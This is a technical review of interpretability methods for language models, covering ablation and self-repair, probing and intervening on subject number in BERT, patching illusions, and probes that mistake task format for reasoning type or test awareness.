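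Experiments that delete parts of a model, rather than properties, also provide evidence of compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention module with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the word the model had originally preferred. A later attention module often raised its own contribution to that word. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

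Each attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in models from several families, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and ablation sometimes raised the score.

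Possibly 30 per cent of the effect came from normalisation. Before computing the scores, a model divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's length. An ablation usually shortens the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. This can happen even after the last layer, where no component is left to compensate.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2 on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary. Three heads write the name to the output. Deleting them reduces Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Deleting both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of deleting each alone. A researcher who deleted only the first three heads would greatly underestimate their importance.

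It is disputed whether such backups switch on after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength λ, where 1 is the original value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the counterpart's value. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

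E(λ) = own + γλ

A component that switched on only after a loss would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. These 52 counteract the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens their effect. The evidence comes from one task and from components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

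Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes the removal of ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. As more of these heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the copied word almost stopped suppressing it.

The work of Ahmad and colleagues also bears on what "deleting" a direction means. If an ablation sets a neuron to the value v, the strength of the signal becomes

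λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values for the two statements, and Δ is the counterpart's value minus the original one. Suppose the neuron is at 5 for a true statement and at 7 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 0 gives λ = 6 for the true statement and λ = −6 for the false one. The signal for "true" becomes six times as strong in the first case, and in the second it replaces the signal for "false". Projecting out a direction also sets a component to zero, so unless zero lies midway between the two classes, the later layers receive a strong signal for one of them.

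## Subject number in BERT: changing a property instead of deleting it

Researchers can switch a property to another value instead of deleting it. If BERT chooses verbs by the number of the subject, changing "singular" to "plural" in its activations should make it prefer "lock" where it had preferred "locks". This is a more specific prediction than a loss of accuracy. General damage to the activations may reduce BERT's accuracy to about half, the level of random guessing, but it is unlikely to make BERT choose the wrong form nearly every time.

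Canby and colleagues compared deleting a property with changing it, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where a mask hides the verb. BERT is correct if it gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The verb must agree with "boy", so "keys" should make no difference. A good intervention therefore changes the subject's number without changing the nearby noun's number.

### Six ways to intervene

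All six methods alter the activation at the mask. Two of them, repeated projection and RLACE, delete subject number. RLACE looks for the subspace whose removal most reduces the performance of the best linear probe.

AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same classifiers as repeated projection but puts something in place of what it removes. If the classifiers' directions w₁ to wₙ have length 1 and are at right angles, the new activation is

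h' = Ph + sα(|w₁·h|w₁ + … + |wₙ·h|wₙ)

Here P projects out all the directions, s is +1 for one grammatical number and −1 for the other, and α sets the strength of the change. With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8) again, and singular on the positive side, projection gives (0.8, −0.6), which lies on the boundary between singular and plural if the classifier's constant is zero. AlterRep with α = 1 gives (−0.4, −2.2), which is as far on the plural side as h was on the singular side.

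The other three methods are gradient-based. They train an MLP probe for subject number and then adjust the activation until this probe predicts the other number. The simplest, FGSM, does so in one step:

h' = h − ε × sign(gradient of the probe's loss for the new number)

Every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by ε in the direction that lowers the loss. PGD takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit, and AutoAttack combines several such procedures. All three were designed to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture, so it matters how we check that they changed more than the probe's answer.

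### Scoring an intervention with separate probes

Canby and colleagues used 40 per cent of their Wikipedia sentences to train the probes behind the interventions, another 40 per cent to train validation probes, and the rest for testing. They used the validation probes only to evaluate the interventions, and trained them only on unaltered activations.

The two nouns' grammatical numbers are correlated in ordinary text. Among test sentences with a nearby noun of this kind, that noun is singular about 86 per cent of the time when the subject is singular and about 71 per cent when the subject is plural. To avoid the correlated-features problem that Kumar and colleagues described, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a subset in which the two numbers are independent. On unaltered last-layer activations, these probes identified the subject's number correctly 97.3 per cent of the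 time and the nearby noun's number 94.4 per cent of the time.

The scores compare probabilities using total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With only two values, it is simply the difference in the probability of either one. The formulas are:

completeness of a change = 1 − d(probe's output, all probability on the new value)

completeness of a deletion = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × d(probe's output, equal probabilities)

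intervention selectivity = 1 − d(output after, output before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The first two use the validation probe for subject number, and k is the number of possible values. The third uses the probe for the nearby noun, and m is the largest possible shift from that probe's original output.

Suppose an intervention is meant to make "boy" plural. Afterwards, the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.76. That is a shift of 0.19 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 1 − 0.19/0.95, or 0.8. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7, or about 0.85.

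Reliability is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing scores close to 0. In these experiments, selectivity is measured on only one other property, so an intervention could destroy information about the verb's meaning without lowering its score.

### Why the deletion scores so low

In BERT's last layer, AlterRep has a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Repeated projection, with the same kind of classifiers, has a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. Each method's scores are from the strength that gave it the highest reliability. The two methods disturb the nearby noun about equally, so the difference in reliability comes almost entirely from completeness.

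A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83. The score does not show whether this was the right number.

Canby and colleagues explain the gap by noting that every subject is either singular or plural, so BERT never produces an activation that means "neither singular nor plural". Deleting number is therefore meant to produce a state that may not exist in the model, while changing number is meant to produce one that occurs in BERT all the time.

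The same fact could also be explained by a flaw in the measurement. The validation probes were trained only on natural activations. An activation switched to plural may resemble those, but one with its number deleted may not, and a probe can output arbitrary probabilities on inputs unlike its training data. If so, a confident prediction is not evidence that the activation still encodes number.

Measuring completeness against equal probabilities adds to this problem. In the test set, 69.8 per cent of subjects are singular, and the subset used to train the validation probes kept the same proportions. If a deletion removed every trace of number, a probe might give "singular" a probability of 0.698 for every sentence. These outputs would contain no information about the subject's number, yet completeness would be only 1 − 2 × (0.698 − 0.5), or about 0.60.

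Canby and colleagues defend the target in an appendix. They argue that a new probe trained after a deletion can learn which number is more common, but the frozen model cannot adapt, so an activation without number should favour neither value. This is a reasonable aim for the model, but the validation probe has its own constant term, fitted to unequal classes, so its preference for "singular" need not match any preference in BERT's output layer. Refitting a probe after the deletion would help separate the two explanations.

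### The ranking depends on the model

The table gives each method's highest reliability in the last layer of five models. Canby and colleagues left out some methods for the two largest models to save computing time.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection (deletes) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (deletes) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
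| AlterRep (changes) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (changes) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (changes) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack (changes) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

AlterRep scores much higher than repeated projection in BERT, but lower in Pythia at all three sizes. The argument that every subject has number therefore can't fully explain AlterRep's lead in BERT, since it applies equally to every model. The gradient-based methods do best in every model except BERT.

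An earlier version of the paper tested only BERT and concluded that non-linear interventions were more reliable in early and middle layers, that linear ones were more reliable in later layers, and that deletions were far less reliable than changes. The version cited here, which Canby and colleagues published in December 2025, adds the other four models and concludes that non-linear interventions are "almost always more reliable". The gradient-based methods score highest in every layer of every model, except in BERT's layers 10 to 12, where AlterRep leads.

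One possible reason is that models store number in a non-linear form in their middle layers. The last layer has to make the difference accessible to a linear output layer, while earlier activations still pass through many non-linear steps. This explanation fits Pythia 160M, where the linear methods were more reliable in the first and last layers than in between, but not GPT-2, where repeated projection and AlterRep became much less reliable in the last layer.

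MLP validation probes might bias the comparison towards interventions based on MLP probes. Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear validation probes for BERT and Pythia 160M and got a similar ranking, though AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. The validation probes could still be wrong about an intervention's effect, because a change designed to cause errors in one classifier often causes errors in others trained on similar data. Training the validation probes on different sentences only partly protects against this.

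*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* later reported a different ranking on the same collection of sentences. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, AlterRep had a reliability of 0.774, compared with 0.424 for FGSM and 0.469 for PGD. In Pythia 70M, AlterRep was less reliable than the other two, at 0.488 compared with about 0.61. "Almost always" therefore seems too strong for models outside the original five.

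The study's own method, HDMI, scored highest on both models, with 0.872 and 0.892. It uses no probe to make the change. At the last layer, it moves the activation along

(output weights of "lock") − (output weights of "locks")

which directly raises the score of the first form relative to the second. HDMI is an effective way to control the verb, but the resulting change of verb is no evidence that the model uses subject number. The same recipe could make a model prefer "banana" to "locks" without altering any property that the two words express.

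### What happens to the verb

Validation probes measure only the intervention itself, so Canby and colleagues tested its effect on the model by passing the altered activations from the last layer to the output layer and comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms. Before any intervention, BERT chose the right form 98.62 per cent of the time. At high strengths, AlterRep and the gradient-based methods made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time, while deletions had smaller effects.

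Canby and colleagues take the link between completeness and the effect on verbs as support for their scores, but part of this link follows from the design. A perfect change of number should bring accuracy close to zero, whereas a perfect deletion should leave the model guessing. Accuracy would fall by about 49 points if the model guessed evenly, but by only 29 if it always chose the singular form. So even a complete deletion can have a much smaller effect than a change.

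The most reliable settings also did not always produce the largest effects. In Pythia 160M, the gradient-based methods affected the verb most at strengths where completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was well below its level at the most reliable setting. Someone who chose the strength only by its effect on behaviour would have picked an intervention that also disturbed the nearby noun.

The reversal of BERT's choices is better evidence that BERT uses this representation than a fall to 50 per cent would have been. Canby and colleagues still do not claim that BERT necessarily does the task with it, and they note that the results might have differed in earlier layers.

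### Where BERT uses the number of the subject

Information about number has to get from "boy" to the mask somewhere in the network. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues traced this route in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) by applying repeated projection to one token at a time. They chose the verb task because a model can't solve it without information about number.

A linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly in every layer of BERT. At the mask, the probe could not read number before the first layer, because the mask is the same whichever verb it hides. The information it could read then increased and was nearly complete by the middle layers.

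By contrast, deleting number at the subject lowered accuracy on the verb only up to layer 8, and deleting it at the mask lowered accuracy only after layer 9. So in the last layers, a probe can still read number perfectly from the subject's activation, but BERT's choice of verb no longer depends on that information. Probe accuracy at the subject is the same before and after this point, so it can't show where BERT stops using the information.

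The probes for nouns and verbs also found different directions, which were roughly opposite in the first six layers and close to perpendicular in later ones. When Lasri and colleagues deleted the verb probe's directions from the subject, or the noun probe's directions from the mask, BERT's accuracy hardly changed. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs also predicted number almost perfectly, but deleting its directions at the mask had little effect. A researcher who had trained only this combined probe might have concluded that BERT doesn't use number at the mask.

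These swaps also serve as a control. They remove directions that carry information about number for another kind of word, which makes them a closer comparison than random directions. Since they caused no damage, it is less likely that the harmful deletions worked by disrupting the model in general. Lasri and colleagues ran the random-direction control too.

To find out how information about the subject's number reaches the mask, they blocked attention between tokens over ranges of layers. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the mask from attending to the subject over many layers lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while stopping all tokens from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reaches the mask through other tokens.

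Canby and colleagues made all their interventions at the mask. Deleting number there in an early layer has little effect on the verb, because later layers can still copy number to the mask from other tokens. An intervention in an early layer can get a high reliability score even though the verb BERT predicts does not depend on the activation that was changed.

### A change that works through an inactive pathway

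Even an intervention that reverses the model's answer may not have found what the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, made this argument about patching along a single direction v. If h is the original activation and h* comes from another input, the patched activation is

h + (v·h* − v·h)v

Such a patch changes the output as intended only if activations differ along v when the property differs and moving them along v can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that two unrelated parts of v can each meet one of these requirements. One part varies with the property but isn't used later in the model, while the other can affect the output but normally stays constant.

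Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first coordinate varies but does not affect the output, the second affects the output but is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Patched part | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
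| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch turns the difference of 4 in the first coordinate into a change of 2 in each of the first two coordinates. The second coordinate is now 2, a value it never has on a real input, and it adds 4 to the output. The patch gives exactly the right answer without changing the third coordinate.

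Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, on the task in which John gives a drink to someone and the model must name Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues still used distributed alignment search to look for a direction inside it. This method optimises a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. The table shows how far each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one (100 per cent means the lead is gone) and how often the wrong name scored higher.

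| Patched part of GPT-2 | Reduction in lead (%) | Wrong name wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Best direction within them | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the block's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Patching one direction removed almost half of the lead, but patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. The block has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions, most of the patch's effect disappeared. If the direction normally carried the signal, removing a part with no effect on later computation should have made little difference.

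They do not reject patching in general. The direction in the residual stream passed the equivalent test, keeping an effect of 127.5 per cent. They argue that this kind of error is most likely in MLP blocks between two components that communicate with each other.

The problem affects some interventions on subject number more than others. In the tiny network, a linear probe that starts from zero weights keeps a weight of zero on the second coordinate, because that coordinate is always zero in its training data. AlterRep with this probe and α = 1 would turn (1, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −1), an activation the network produces for the input −1. An MLP probe usually starts from random weights, and these training data provide no signal to correct its weights on the second coordinate. FGSM would then change that coordinate by the full ε, however weakly the probe responds to it. Few coordinates in a real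 model are exactly constant, but many vary little, and validation probes do not test which coordinates caused the verb to change.

### Is the inactive pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The proposed test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated, but also say the examples have advanced the field.

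The tiny network shows why the definition is open to dispute. With x = 1, the activation (1, 0, 1) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5, 0), which lies along the supposedly illusory direction, and the remainder (0.5, −0.5, 1). The first part contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the output, and the remainder contributes −1 + 1 = 0. In this description, the "illusory" direction produces the whole output. Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour equally well.

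Makelov and colleagues concede this in a footnote about the example. They answer that in GPT-2 the same redescription would have to mix the activations of two separate parts of the model, an MLP block and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components happens to contain two signals that cancel exactly. The argument is persuasive where a model has clearly separate components, but less so within a single activation, such as the one at BERT's mask, where no choice of axes is obviously right.

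Later work examines how often the problem occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a model's natural activations from "pernicious" ones, and defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the experimenters planted such pathways in language models, so they knew which interventions relied on them. When the direction for distributed alignment search was optimised with pathways visible in single units present, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions on a gender task worked mainly through planted pathways.

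In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units operating outside their normal range. Optimised interventions evidently use hidden pathways when these exist, but single units seldom provide them in ordinary models. This does not rule out the case that Makelov and colleagues described, in which a direction spread over thousands of units reaches a value it never normally has while each unit stays within its usual range.

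## Reasoning type in Qwen3 and task identity in Llama: perfect probes that fail further tests

The kind of reasoning a problem requires is harder to isolate than the number of a sentence's subject, because researchers usually take each kind of reasoning from a different dataset. A probe can score perfectly just by recognising the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained such a probe on Qwen3-14B and then tried to find out what it had detected.

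### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction infers the best explanation of an observation. Sahoo and colleagues used 250 problems of each kind.

| Label | Dataset | Task | Answer options | Qwen3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2 |
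| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choosing what best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2 |

Each problem's label came from its dataset, not from a check of the problem itself. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the activation of the last prompt token identified the labels of held-out problems with 100 per cent accuracy. The activations of the three groups therefore differ consistently. Random-label controls can't show what the difference is, because they measure how much a probe can memorise, not which of two coinciding properties it detects.

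A probe trained to name the dataset necessarily scored 100 per cent too, because the two sets of labels are the same apart from their names. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two datasets with four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so it did not depend on the number of options alone.

They also report that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3 per cent accuracy. This figure is probably a mistake, because a classifier that labels every two-option problem "abductive" and every four-option problem "deductive" would get 500 of the 750 problems right, or 66.7 per cent.

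### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each activation from the problem's dataset, its number of options and the length of Qwen3's answer. They subtracted this prediction from the activation and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes scored about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. They conclude that the original separation was "entirely format-driven".

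The test could hardly have had any other result. If the dataset is the only predictor and there is no penalty, the best prediction for an activation is the average of its dataset, which leaves

r = h − μ_dataset

The remainders from each dataset average zero, and each dataset supplies exactly one kind of reasoning, so the remainders for each kind of reasoning also average zero. *LEACE* proves that a linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess when all the class averages are equal. The number of options doesn't change this, because the dataset determines it. The ridge penalty makes the averages only approximately equal.

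Suppose Qwen3 had a coordinate that was 1 whenever it reasoned deductively and 0 otherwise, and that later layers used it. The coordinate's average would be 1 for LogiQA and 0 for the other datasets. Subtracting each dataset's average would make the coordinate 0 for every problem, so the probe would score at chance, as it did.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about checking an erasure on the data used to fit it, where performance is at chance "by construction". It also describes a better measurement for two correlated properties, which tests whether a classifier can still predict one property among examples that share the other. That test is impossible here because each dataset contains only one kind of reasoning.

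Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the answer length. This would be less drastic, but differences in topic and vocabulary would remain. Regressing out answer length is also questionable, because length may depend on how the model reasons.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Neither the perfect accuracy on these problems nor the fall to chance can distinguish a representation of reasoning from a representation of the dataset, so the fall is not evidence that Qwen3 lacks a representation of reasoning type.

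### Written explanations and steering

Two other tests did not depend on the regression. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues used Qwen3's last-layer activations to measure how similar its written explanations were to short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description matched the dataset's label in 42.5 per cent of cases. They call this only marginally above chance and infer that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. But with 750 explanations the standard error would be less than 2 points, so a result 9 points above chance is unlikely to be luck. The explanations do differ between datasets, though this difference too could reflect the datasets' topics.

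In the second test, they steered the model at layer 32 along the difference between the average activations of two kinds of reasoning. They applied this to at most 15 problems that Qwen3 had answered wrongly. Steering corrected 40.0 per cent of them, while 20 random directions of the same length corrected 31.7 per cent on average. With 15 problems, that is 6 against 4.75. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well as the real one, which gives

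p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

With 20 random directions, p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so the real direction had to beat all of them to reach the usual 5 per cent level. A test this small could easily miss a real effect. A significant result would also have been ambiguous, because the direction that separated the two kinds of reasoning also separated two datasets.

### Crossing the property with the format

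To separate two properties, a researcher needs examples of every combination. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) did this for another property that probes seem to detect easily, whether a prompt is a test or an ordinary user's request. Earlier studies had mostly compared benchmark questions with chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova added chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning benchmark as conversational test prompts. The table shows how often linear probes on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

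| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to recognise the format. It misclassified 94.5 per cent of the chat requests rewritten in the benchmark layout and every conversational test prompt. Rewriting chat requests in a formal tone without that layout had almost no effect on its classifications.

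The second probe's much better results do not show that Llama represents being tested. Test prompts and ordinary requests both appeared in both formats, but all the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the test prompts did. The probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter instead.

For reasoning, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, provide material that would allow a fuller crossing. They gave models a rule, such as "All things that were in the bag are white", and a second statement, such as "These balls are white". Asked for an explanation, a model should answer that the balls were in the bag. Asked what follows, it should answer that neither this nor its negation does. They built 216 problems of each kind from the same premises and nearly the same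 answer options. A probing experiment could use them as follows:

1. Give the model each pair of premises twice, once asking what follows and once asking what would explain the second statement.
2. Present both versions in several formats, with the same labels and answer options.
3. Keep all versions of a pair in either the training set or the test set, and test on formats and wordings of the question that did not occur in training.
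4. Train a classifier on the text alone, to see how far surface differences go. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires such a classifier, along with random labels, when a property is defined by the difference between two sets of items.
5. Patch activations from one version into the other and check whether the model switches to the other version's answer.

Each format now contains both kinds of reasoning, so subtracting a format's average activation would no longer make the averages for deduction and abduction equal. The last step also has a clear predicted result, because the two versions have different right answers in all eight logical patterns that Abe and colleagues used.

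A model may not use the kind of reasoning that a question asks for. GPT-4, without examples, answered 41.67 per cent of the abductive problems correctly, while 51.85 per cent of its answers to those problems matched the key for deduction. A probe that separates the two versions may therefore detect the kind of reasoning the question asks for rather than the kind the model uses. Comparing abductive questions that the model answered as abduction with those it answered as deduction would help distinguish these possibilities.

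### A perfect probe where a replacement does nothing

In the Qwen3 study, the probe's label was the problem. Even with a good label and an accurate probe, an intervention can fail because it changes too little of the model. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found this with in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a task, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then a new word. The eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and naming its opposite.

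Their probe averaged the activations for each task and assigned a new activation to the task with the nearest average. From layer 4 onwards, it identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy at the last token of the examples. At the first token of the new input, its accuracy peaked at 83.3 per cent in layer 12.

They then averaged the activations at one position over ten prompts for a source task and inserted the result at the same position in prompts for a target task. They counted a transfer if Llama performed the source task on the new input. At both positions, the transfer rate was 0 per cent in each of the 28 layers, and Llama continued with the target task. It still performed the target task with 100 per cent accuracy when they replaced the activation of the last example token in layer 14 with zeros.

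Replacing many activations at once gave a different result. The table shows the transfer rate in layer 8 from replacing the activations at some or all of the tokens in the examples' answers, averaged over three pairs of tasks that transferred well.

| Answer tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

For the pair "write in capitals" and "repeat the word", replacing all the example tokens transferred the task in 96 per cent of 50 trials. Replacing only the answers transferred it in 94 per cent, and replacing only the inputs never did. This was one of the best pairs. The average transfer rate over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7 per cent, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent.

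### Why one position is not enough

A simple vote shows how a model can use every position and yet ignore a change at any one of them. Suppose each of 19 answer tokens contributes +1 for capitals or −1 for repetition, and the model follows the sign of the sum:

19 votes for capitals: sum = 19

One vote replaced: sum = 18 − 1 = 17

The model writes capitals in both cases, although every token contributed to the decision. In this example, ten replacements would reverse the answer. Reversing Llama's answer took more replacements in most trials, so its computation is not a simple majority vote, but the same principle applies.

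By the time researchers replace an activation in layer 8, information from that position has already reached later tokens through the layers below. A transfer also counts only if the whole answer changes, so the measure misses smaller shifts in the probabilities. A transfer rate of zero at one position therefore shows that this activation can't redirect the model by itself, but the model may still use it.

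The successful replacements exchanged whole activations, not just the part that the probe reads, so they do not show that the model uses the same feature as the probe. Transfer also depended on the form of the answer. It was 0 per cent between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop, even though the operation is the same. It was 95 to 100 per cent between two versions of a sentiment task, one answered with "positive" or "negative" and the other with "good" or "bad". Cheng and Zhang conclude that Llama stores templates for the output rather than abstract tasks. If so, their probe may also have detected a template.

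The title of their paper is also too general, because replacing the activation at a single position can work. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and took the activation at the final arrow, from which the model predicts its answer. They then inserted this activation into a prompt without examples. Across several models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the normal accuracy, whereas the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent without it. The inserted activation could also override examples of another task. When the prompt contained past-tense examples but the inserted activation came from the "-ing" task, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

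Cheng and Zhang report no test at the final token of the prompt, so the two results do not conflict. Each example may hold part of the information, which the model then collects at that token.

How much it collects there may depend on the task. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, patched the final token in LLaMA-7B. This worked for naming capital cities, a task that one example can make clear. It hardly worked when the model had to answer 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones, a rule that takes several examples to infer. On the simpler version of this task, where guessing would score 50 per cent, accuracy was 78 per cent with normal examples, 57 per cent after patching the final token and 66 per cent after patching the answer tokens of all the examples.

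### Counting objects: an effect without an accurate probe

A model's output can also depend on activations from which a probe can decode little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* studied an image transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. The study removed one shape from an image of two, then copied the remaining shape's middle-layer activation from the model's run on the original image into its run on the edited one. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although that shape was in both images. Linear probes could not accurately predict the count from such activations in the same layers.

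The activation probably carried some information about the rest of the image, but not an exact count. In an image with three shapes, copying the activation of one shape raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The probe may also have missed some information, because it had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 coordinates and could detect only linear patterns. The study covers one model and 20 pairs of images, but it shows that low probe accuracy is a poor reason to rule out an activation.

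### Moving an attention head's output to another prompt

Removing an attention head's output may harm the model, a probe may read the task from that output, and restoring the output may repair the harm. These three results together still don't show that the head determines which operation the model performs. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test, which copies the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carries the operation, the model should then add.

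Quirke examined versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen, removing the five heads most specific to clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on those problems, and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Quirke measured repair as

repair = (damage − damage remaining after restoration) / damage

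Restoring the output of the most important of the five heads repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt's tokens, but only 6% when done at the answer's tokens, so the head matters mainly while the model processes the prompt.

Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as probable. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338, or a factor of about 3.8, so the first rise does not show that copying the output transferred the operation. The output evidently carried something about the source prompt in general, which is plausible for a head in the first layer because it can only combine information from the input tokens themselves.

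In eight cases, Quirke tried the fourth test on a head or group of heads that had passed the first three, and none passed. In five of these cases, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose only slightly or fell. In the other three, the controls had comparable effects. The probe and removal results were real, but together they did not show that the model needs these heads because of the information the probe reads.

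Quirke is also cautious about concluding that the models do not use the feature. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. A vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a model suitable for this test. These checks show that such interventions can work, but not that they would detect an operation carried out by attention heads in a large model.

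A single head is also only one of many components that add to the residual stream. If several heads or MLP blocks carry the operation jointly, moving one head's output might have as little effect as replacing one example token did in Llama.

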